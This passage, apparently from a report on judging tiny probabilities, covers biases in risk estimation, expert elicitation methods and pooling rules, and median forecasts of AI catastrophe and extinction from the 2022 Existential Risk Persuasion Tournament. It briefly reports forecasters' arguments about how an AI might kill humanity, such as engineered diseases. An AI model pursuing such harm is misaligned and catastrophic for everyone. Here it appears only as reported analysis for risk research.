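A true probability of 1% then becomes 5.9%, one in a thousand becomes 5.1%, and one in a million becomes 5.0%. Someone who answered this way would give about 5% for any remote danger. The public's 5% estimate for extinction fits this pattern, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the risk is 5%.

Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an unlikely event to be less likely when its probability is written as "1 in 20" than when it is written as "10 in 200", even though the two are equal. But those people were given a probability to judge, whereas FRI's respondents had to supply their own, so the finding doesn't explain the drop in FRI's survey.

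### Risks that come easily to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but words that begin with R are easier to recall, so most people guess the reverse. Yudkowsky (2008) uses this example in a review of biases that may affect judgements of global risks. He also describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which people severely overestimated rare causes of death. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many.

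Even imaginary examples can make people take a small probability more seriously. In a city of ten million, a DNA profile shared by one person in a million would fit about ten people, even though a match sounds like proof of guilt. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors took the possibility of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. According to *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, people facing a frightening danger often fail to distinguish high probabilities from low ones, and exaggerate the benefits of measures against it.

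Films about murderous machines could raise estimates of AI risk by making such a disaster easy to imagine. But nobody can remember a real case of human extinction, which could lower those estimates. In the 1960s the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the worst flood they had experienced as an upper limit on future ones. Because they could easily remember moderate floods, a much larger one seemed less likely to them.

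### Ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters may also be too sure of their estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer to a factual question. Of 1,000 such ranges, 426 missed the true answer, when only about 20 should have.

In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues argue that people are overconfident partly because they don't allow enough for what they don't know. The people in their experiments had a fairly good sense of how much outcomes vary by chance. They also knew they were unsure of the average outcome, but they didn't know how to widen their estimates to allow for this.

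Ignoring the uncertainty in an estimate causes the largest proportional error in the tail. Suppose an engineer knows that a river's highest level each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre. If she is certain of the average, the chance of a flood more than three metres above it is about 0.13%. If her estimate of the average also has a standard error of one metre, the combined standard deviation is about 1.41 metres, and the chance of a flood more than three metres above her estimate is 1.7%. If she ignored that uncertainty, she would underestimate the chance of such a flood by a factor of about 13.

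People can make the opposite mistake when they know the odds exactly. For example, they overestimate the chance of more than 950 heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin, because they don't realize how closely large samples follow the underlying probability. AI risk is more like the engineer's problem than the coin toss, because nobody knows the odds.

### Neglect of scale and time

In a study of scope neglect, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to stop birds drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seem to have pictured one oil-soaked bird and based their answers on that image. A planner who does the same with disasters will value preventing a billion deaths little more than preventing a million.

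People's estimates can also change too little when the period they cover gets longer. During a forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues asked how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk were constant, a 40% chance over three months would imply 1 − 0.6² = 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, much closer to the 28% that their three-month figure implied.

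The mistake can make an estimate too high or too low. People who judge the next ten years to be as dangerous as the whole century may have overestimated the ten-year risk or underestimated the risk over the century. The inconsistency shows only that at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Described risks and experienced ones

People who know a small probability may still give it too much or too little weight when they act. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 that a person facing a described gamble behaves as if each probability *p* were

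*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ, which sets the shape of their probability-weighting curve, at 0.69 for losses. At that value, people treat a 1% chance of losing money as if it were about 4%. The curve is a poor guide to how people treat a one-in-a-million chance, because it was fitted to choices involving moderate probabilities. In earlier work, Tversky and Kahneman had warned that people may either ignore or overweight very unlikely events.

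People who learn the odds from experience often give small probabilities too little weight. In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Some people read the odds, while others had to learn them by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, to see sample outcomes. Among those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

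Small samples explain much of this gap. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Recent outcomes also seem to count for more than earlier ones, so an early loss may have little influence on the final choice.

People can overestimate the probability of a rare event and still give it too little weight in their decisions. In an experiment reported in *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, participants repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. They overestimated how often the large loss occurred, yet chose as if it were rarer than it was. A field study in the same paper found that after suicide bombings, people believed the risk had just gone down but behaved more cautiously.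 People's probability estimates may therefore reveal little about how they would act.

An engineer who has watched an AI system complete thousands of tasks safely is like the people who pressed the buttons, while a minister who reads a report about the system is more like those who read the odds. The two could disagree about a precaution even if they accepted the same probability.

### Missing causes and vivid stories

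Risk analysts often break a disaster down into its possible causes. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice when causes are missing. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes, for a car that won't start. The full version listed six kinds of cause, including a flat battery and a faulty ignition, and "all other problems". People who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

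Another group saw the tree with three of its six causes removed. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have added that share to "all other problems", for a total of about 47%. They attributed only 14% to that category and moved most of the missing share to the causes still on the diagram. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Someone who examines four ways AI could cause a catastrophe and finds each unlikely may make the same mistake by overlooking other ways, as may someone who finds four safeguards inadequate and overlooks others.

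Naming the possible causes of an event can raise people's estimates of its probability even when those estimates are already too high. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%, and the true figure was about 92%. When other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when people judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, although the true figure was about 8%. Splitting up the category, which psychologists call "unpacking", improved the estimate for the common kind of death but made the estimate for the rare kind much worse.

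Adding detail to a scenario can make people judge it more likely, even though added detail can't raise its probability. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. The average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the two powers a reason to suspend relations, which made the suspension easier to believe.

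However, describing the paths to an outcome can also make it seem *less* likely if each path comes with a number. Karmarkar (2022) found this in 13 experiments, even when people knew the total probability. In some cases, people lowered their estimate after learning about an additional path, even though that path raised the true probability. A minister who hears that there is a 10% chance of disaster may therefore worry less after learning that it consists of ten separate 1% chances.

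One theory that could explain both results is that people roughly average probabilities when they should multiply or add them. This would make them overestimate the chance that a whole chain of events happens and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternatives does. Two necessary steps with chances of 50% and 2% have a 1% chance of both happening, but the average is 26%. Ten separate 1% chances add up to 10%, but their average is 1%.

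### Why a list of biases doesn't settle the direction

Most of these tendencies can push an estimate of AI risk either way.

| Tendency | Can raise the estimate when | Can lower it when |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The answer scale consists of whole percentages | The question comes with examples of very rare events |
| Availability | Films and news stories supply vivid images | People look for a past case and find none |
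| Overconfidence | A forecaster is nearly certain of disaster | A forecaster is nearly certain that nothing will happen |
| Neglect of time span | The question covers a short period | The question covers a long period |
| Description or experience | People know the risk only from reports | People have used AI for years without serious harm |
| Response to detail | One detailed story makes disaster seem plausible | The analysis omits causes or divides them into many small numbers |

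Critics can cite anchoring, science fiction and the conjunction fallacy as reasons an estimate is too high, or missing causes, narrow ranges and uneventful experience as reasons it is too low. But we can't tell from these lists how large each effect is among the people who made the estimates. In a hypothetical case, a panel puts a risk at 1%, and a planner thinks some biases may have raised that figure by a factor of up to 100 while others may have lowered it by a factor of up to 30. The corrected figure could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 30%.

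The finding that people overestimate small probabilities doesn't show whether a particular estimate of extinction risk is too high. Lichtenstein and colleagues could show that people overestimated rare causes of death because they had the death records. To apply the same correction to a panel's 5% estimate of extinction risk, a planner would need to know that the true risk is well below 5%, which is the question at issue. If the true risk is 20%, the panel could still have answered 5% despite a tendency to compress estimates toward a middle value, because individual members can err in either direction and other biases could have pulled the answer down.

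Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) distinguish between judgements that agree with the facts and judgements that agree with one another. Where the facts are unavailable, they suggest testing whether people give similar answers to similar questions and different answers to different ones. The public's estimates of extinction risk fail the first part of this test badly, since similar questions have produced answers of 5% and 1 in 15 million, which can't both be right. This is a good reason to put little weight on either number, but not to prefer the lower one.

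### What training and comparisons can correct

Short courses can improve ordinary forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes four years of tournaments in which less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), forecasters who trained for about half an hour were more accurate than a control group that read popular articles about forecasting. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. People who saw animated material did better than those who saw a static version.

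The benefit of training is not always detectable. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares 214 newcomers randomly assigned to training in one of these tournaments with 199 who received none. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Their written explanations showed more of these strategies, but their forecasts were not reliably more accurate. Planners should therefore be wary of trusting an estimate just because the explanation for it uses these strategies.

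Training also seems to reduce overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that thousands of forecasters were only about 3 percentage points too confident on average, and that training narrowed the gap. But overconfidence was worst in the forecasters' most confident forecasts, and a 3-point error that hardly matters at 50% would be 30 times as large as a true probability of 0.1%.

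These studies provide little evidence about very small probabilities, partly because of how tournaments measure accuracy. The usual measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost exactly zero. Lowering a forecast from 40% to 30% for such an event improves the score by 0.07, about 700 times as much as lowering it from 1% to one in a million. A forecaster can therefore do very well in a tournament without being able to tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

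Comparing a risk with a known one can help people estimate small probabilities. During an interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that deadly allergies were probably more common than lightning strikes and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer was about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was nearly right.

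In that case a reference probability raised the estimate, whereas in the extinction survey the examples coincided with far lower estimates. Rodriguez could connect the two risks through facts she knew about allergies and lightning. Nothing similar connects lightning to AI, so a person may just use the lightning figure as an anchor. Karger thinks reference probabilities will generally help, because few people have any feel for a one-in-a-million chance, but he acknowledges that one successful example doesn't show that they do.

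Researchers can test such methods on questions with known answers, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, before they use them on extinction. Karger suggests working up through harder cases, such as how likely lightning is to kill a person in 50 years' time. The past rate would still be relevant, but technology might have changed it by then. Success on these questions would make a method more credible for AI risk, though applying it to an event with no past rate would still be a matter of judgement.

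In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI listed better methods for small probabilities as one of five possible research topics. By September 2024, a project led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov had found that some ways of asking gave more accurate answers than others. But the project had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold in the full experiment.

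## Structured expert elicitation and how estimates are combined

Structured expert judgement can limit these errors by fixing in advance how to question experts and combine their answers. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for health-care decisions, describes five protocols in common use, including Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. Delphi and IDEA aim to improve experts' answers through feedback and discussion. The classical model tests the experts and gives more weight to those who perform better.

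### Delphi and IDEA

RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone, so nobody can anchor on the first number spoken in a meeting. A facilitator then circulates all the answers and reasons without names, which keeps a famous or forceful panellist from swaying the others. Experts with extreme answers must justify them, which can bring out information that only one person has. Everyone then answers again, and the process may repeat.

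Panellists' answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. Beard and colleagues warn that some panellists may shift toward the group just to produce a tidy result, and that the choice of panel can decide the outcome. They still recommend wider use of Delphi and similar methods for existential risk. At the time, they knew of no Delphi study that had produced a probability of existential catastrophe. Researchers have since used the method for AI cyber risk.

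The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines experts' individual estimates without seeking consensus. Experts first investigate the question and answer it alone, which limits anchoring. They then discuss their differences, which can bring up evidence that some of them overlooked or show that they understood the question differently. They estimate again in private, so nobody has to defer to a senior colleague. Finally, an analyst combines the estimates with a formula, so the experts aren't under pressure to compromise on a number.

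IDEA also tries to reduce overconfidence through the order of its questions. For an uncertain quantity, it asks for four things:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best estimate
4. the expert's confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Experts have to think about both extremes before they give a best estimate, so that the estimate doesn't anchor them. They can also choose a range that means something to them and say how sure they are of it, which may be easier than working out the limits of a 98% range.

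Analysts then stretch or shrink each range to a common confidence level, and their method matters if the tail is fat. Suppose an expert on the city's industrial accidents gives a lowest loss of $10 million, a highest of $1 billion and a best estimate of $100 million, and is 50% confident that the loss will fall within that range. To get a 90% range, a simple rule multiplies both distances from the best estimate by 90/50, or 1.8. The new range runs from *minus* $62 million to $1.7 billion. If the analyst applies the same rule to the logarithms of the losses, the range runs from $1.6 million to $6.3 billion, with an upper limit nearly four times as high.

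Organisers can run IDEA remotely. In the case study from *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight randomly chosen groups used the four-step format to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The outcomes later became known, so the estimates could be checked.

Some experts reject questions about extreme events. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not do the same, and had the experts imagine what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful estimates with reasonable consensus. Only one still called the event impossible, arguing that public health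 measures would always stop it. However, imagining the disease in such detail may have raised their estimates.

### The classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to measure how far to trust an expert's stated uncertainty. Experts answer the planner's questions and also "seed questions" from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

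For each question, the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares these expected shares *p* with the shares *s* observed over *N* seed questions:

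2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The sum is the relative entropy, which is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are accurate and there are many questions, the whole expression approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance deviations. The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a result at least this far from the expected shares.

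Suppose two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Test result | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

For Ana, the calculation is 20 × (0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)) = 1.50, and the empty bin adds nothing. Ben's 90% ranges missed the true value five times out of ten, so he is badly overconfident.

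Small differences between calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare two experts who gave identical 90% ranges for ten questions and differed in only four of their medians. One scored 0.83, the maximum with ten questions, and the other scored 0.39. The chi-square curve is also a poor approximation with so few questions, and they recommend using at least 15 where time allows. They treat a score of about 0.05 as a rough threshold for good calibration, and 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 fell below it.

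A well-calibrated expert may still be of little use if her ranges are very wide. The model therefore also calculates an information score, which for a single question is

Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the share of the whole scale that bin *i* covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores only 0.04. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

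An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration is below a cutoff. If Ana's average information score is 1 and Ben's is 2, their weights before any cutoff are 0.68 and 0.028. Ana then gets 96% of the total weight, even though Ben's answers are more informative. With a cutoff of 0.05, Ben would have no influence. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one whose combined distribution has the highest product of calibration and information on the seed questions. The cutoff also ensures that, in the long run, experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe.

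The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions, but it provides little information about the far tail. The analyst has to turn each expert's three values into a full curve. Under the usual settings, every curve extends past the lowest and highest values that any expert gave by 10% of the distance between them. If the lowest value for the city's accident loss is close to zero and the highest is $2 billion, all the curves end at about $2.2 billion. A $20 billion accident then has a probability of zero, although no expert called it impossible. A logarithmic scale moves the endpoint further out but doesn't remove it. A planner who cares about losses of that size has to ask the experts about them directly.

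### Whether performance weights improve the result

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from between 2006 and 2015, on topics including volcanic eruptions, invasive carp and melting ice sheets. Colson and Cooke scored each combined distribution by multiplying its calibration score by its information score. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4, when tested on the seed questions used to set the weights.

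That comparison is biased towards performance weights, because some experts will have scored well on the seed questions by luck. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But the typical advantage fell to a factor of 1.44. When they averaged over splits of all sizes and added 40 older studies, performance weights did better in 54 of 73.

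The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the average performance-weighted calibration score was about 75% of the equally weighted one. Colson and Cooke consider this a small loss, since calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands. For many decisions, a much narrower range is worth that loss, but a planner who mainly fears an outcome beyond the stated range may prefer equal weights.

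Critics have questioned the evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same approach on more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

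Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is the correct 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it was.

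The objection to that test is convincing, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute. With ten seed questions, the 80% split leaves only two to test on. Results also vary between studies, and in one on surgical procedures, performance weights did less than half as well as equal weights by Colson and Cooke's measure. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. All these tests use seed questions, because the quantities that planners ask experts about rarely become known.

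### Averaging numbers and averaging distributions

Another mistake is to average experts' best estimates and ignore their ranges. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, cites an earlier comparison of three methods in 49 panels. Averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced the mean error to 3.8 times, and weighting the experts by performance reduced it to 2.2 times.

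The first figure is probably so large because of a few questions on which the averaged forecasts were extremely far off. In Cooke's main data, which cover 40 panels and 698 experts, one averaged forecast missed a very small true value by eight orders of magnitude. He finds that errors in point forecasts have such a fat tail that their average doesn't seem to converge as more forecasts are added. The exact ratio between the methods is therefore unreliable, but there is still good reason to distrust averaged medians, because one extreme answer can dominate them. If nine experts answer 1 and one answers a million, the average is about 100,000.

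Larger panels made this problem slightly worse in Cooke's data. According to Cooke's *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), more experts and more diversity do improve a panel's calibration when the experts give probability distributions. But Darden's *Too many expert opinions in the bunch* cautions that diversity can improve an average of point forecasts and still make an average of probabilities worse.

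Analysts can also go wrong by averaging the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values separately. Suppose one expert answers 5, 15 and 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another answers 40, 50 and 60. Averaging these values gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, which implies a 90% chance that the true value lies between 22.5 and 42.5. But each expert gives that interval only a 12% or 13% chance. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a 90% range of about 6 to 59, with most of the probability near the two experts' medians.

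Colson and Cooke report that averaging the values separately produced distributions with a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine. They note that analysts often use this shortcut without realising that it differs from averaging distributions.

### How the pooling rule sets the tail

The method used to average experts' estimates of a single probability can affect the result more than the choice of experts. If one expert puts the chance of human extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, the arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, while the geometric mean is 0.01%, about 50 times lower.

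| Pooling rule | Combined probability | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.5% | 40 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| Harmonic mean | About 1 in 500,000 | 16,000 |

For estimates of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, the arithmetic mean is half their sum, or about 0.5%. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, which averages the exponents and gives 10⁻⁴. The harmonic mean averages the "1 in X" figures, here 100 and a million, and gives about 1 in 500,000. In the economist Jones's fuller model, a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP on prevention, while the other two results justify spending nothing.

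The arithmetic mean of very unequal probabilities depends almost entirely on the highest. If the sceptical expert said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 300,000. An alarmist therefore has a lot of influence over the arithmetic mean, but an extreme sceptic has even more over the geometric mean. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts think.

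Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't solve the problem, because the geometric mean then depends heavily on which number the analyst chooses. Hanea and Nane report that analysts sometimes make small adjustments, on the order of 10⁻⁸, when an expert gives 0% as a lower value. If nine experts say 1% and the analyst changes a tenth expert's zero to 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean is 0.25%. If the analyst chooses 10⁻¹² instead, it is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 0.9% in both cases.

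The main argument for the arithmetic mean is that it follows from the ordinary rules of probability if one expert's model is right and nobody knows which. Ord and colleagues used the same reasoning to allow for the chance that a safety argument is flawed. A one-in-a-million estimate can't offset a 1% estimate unless there is good reason to think the 1% estimate is wrong.

The geometric mean has the advantage of handling new evidence consistently. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 90%, and both accept that a new finding multiplies the odds by ten. If they update first, their probabilities become 9% and 99%, with an arithmetic mean of 54%. If the analyst averages first and updates afterwards, the result is 89%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 75% in either order. (The odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Averaging odds also avoids a defect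 in the geometric mean of raw probabilities: for estimates of 1% and 99%, it gives 9.95% for the event and 9.95% for its absence, which don't add up to 100%.)

Defenders of the arithmetic mean can answer that the finding should also change how much weight each expert gets. If the finding was much more likely on one expert's view than on the other's, that expert should get more weight. Fixed weights ignore this, so the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after they are updated on the finding.

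Whether the geometric or arithmetic mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. If they share a model and their answers scatter by similar factors above and below the truth, the geometric mean removes much of the noise. If they disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible at all, the arithmetic mean is better because it gives more weight to the possibility that the more worried experts are right. Disagreements about extinction from AI seem closer to the second case. But the arithmetic mean also preserves any upward bias in the high answers, which can arise when experts treat 1% as the smallest number they can give. Planners should therefore see the individual estimates and the reasons for them as well as the average.

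Medians keep one extreme answer from dominating, but they don't combine well across the steps of an argument. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI and the chance that it would then cause extinction.

| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction if it exists | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

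The median estimate for each of the two steps is 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 1.8%. Beard and colleagues warn about this inconsistency, which means that an analyst who breaks a question into steps may change the answer without learning anything new.

### Using experts when nothing similar has happened

The classical model assumes that skill on seed questions carries over to the questions that matter. Hanea and Nane regard questions about future events in the same field as the best seeds, and questions about past events in a neighbouring field as a last resort. For example, one panel had no data on the parasite and oyster species it was studying, so the organisers used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species.

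Events closely related to an AI catastrophe are much harder to find. An organiser could ask AI researchers about next year's AI test scores or cyber incidents, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success at short-term forecasts relates to success at long-term ones. The two kinds of forecast also require different knowledge. A researcher may predict test scores accurately but know little about how governments would respond to a loss of control over AI.

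Skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another, even within a field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared how well experts estimated single quantities with how well they judged the dependence between quantities. Experts who did better at one tended to do worse at the other. Many disasters occur because several safeguards fail together, so a panel chosen for its skill with single quantities could be poor at judging the dependence that matters most.

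Seed questions also test only the moderate part of the tail. They can show whether the truth falls above an expert's 95% value about one time in 20. By the 3/*n* rule, an analyst would need about 3,000 questions without a surprise to check a one-in-a-thousand value. No panel can answer that many, so good calibration on 15 questions is little evidence about an expert's one-in-a-million estimates.

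Adding experts helps less when they share assumptions. In Cooke's 40 panels, the average correlation between experts was 0.39 in where the truth fell within their distributions. If 11 equally good experts had errors correlated to that degree, averaging them would reduce the variance of the error only about as much as averaging this many independent experts:

11 / (1 + 10 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such experts would provide less information than three independent ones. The judgments of experts on advanced AI could be more strongly correlated than this, since many of them read the same papers and know one another.

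Agreement within a panel is not a sign of accuracy either. Cooke found that it didn't predict performance across panels. The experts who agreed most with the others about which outcomes were plausible tended to be better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were poorly calibrated. A planner therefore can't use agreement to find out whether the consensus is right. For example, the physicists who all assumed that black holes would evaporate could have agreed in every round of a Delphi process, whether or not the assumption was true.

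Performance weights could make a shared blind spot worse by excluding a dissenter's estimate. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most commonly used version of the classical model had exactly the same scores as the single best expert, which suggests that this person received all the weight. The result may be the best available estimate of an ordinary quantity, but for an unprecedented risk, an expert who failed the seed questions could be the only one to have noticed a new path to disaster.

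Organisers can guard against this by recruiting people from different fields, asking separately for paths to disaster that nobody else has mentioned, and keeping the reasons behind low-weighted answers. They can also use the classical model for the parts of a problem that have suitable seed questions, such as how quickly companies repair software faults. Even then, the experts may remain very uncertain. Beard and colleagues quote the organisers of a panel on melting ice sheets, who found that their experts were "exceedingly uncertain" about the key question. They count this honesty as a strength in a field where people often overstate their confidence.

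## What forecasting tournaments show about AI and existential risk

Cooke's seed questions test experts on a dozen or so quantities from their own field. Forecasting tournaments do something similar on a larger scale, with questions about future events. Existential risk fits this format poorly because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and good short-range proxies for a long-range disaster are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Karger and Tetlock nevertheless helped run the largest such tournament that year.

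### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some questions were about the next two years and others about human extinction by 2100. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and reasons in discussion with teammates. FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a motive to share good arguments.

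In an account written with FRI, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
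| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters' estimate, but by 2100 it is only eight times as high. Both groups put nearly all of the risk after 2030. The superforecasters' estimates imply that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is about 30 times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, so their near-term estimates depend heavily on the assumption that powerful AI won't arrive early.

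But timing doesn't explain most of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about what such systems would do. People with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, since millions live in remote places and AI would gain little by pursuing them. People with high estimates listed possible means, such as engineered diseases, and pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

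The groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources, and both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. They may have thought that AI risk was underfunded at the time. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing efforts.

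### Four months of argument

Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts only for the long range, and overestimated how worried others were.

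The second finding fits that explanation better than the first does. Someone who honestly believes that today's AI is fairly safe and that much more powerful AI will be deadly would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

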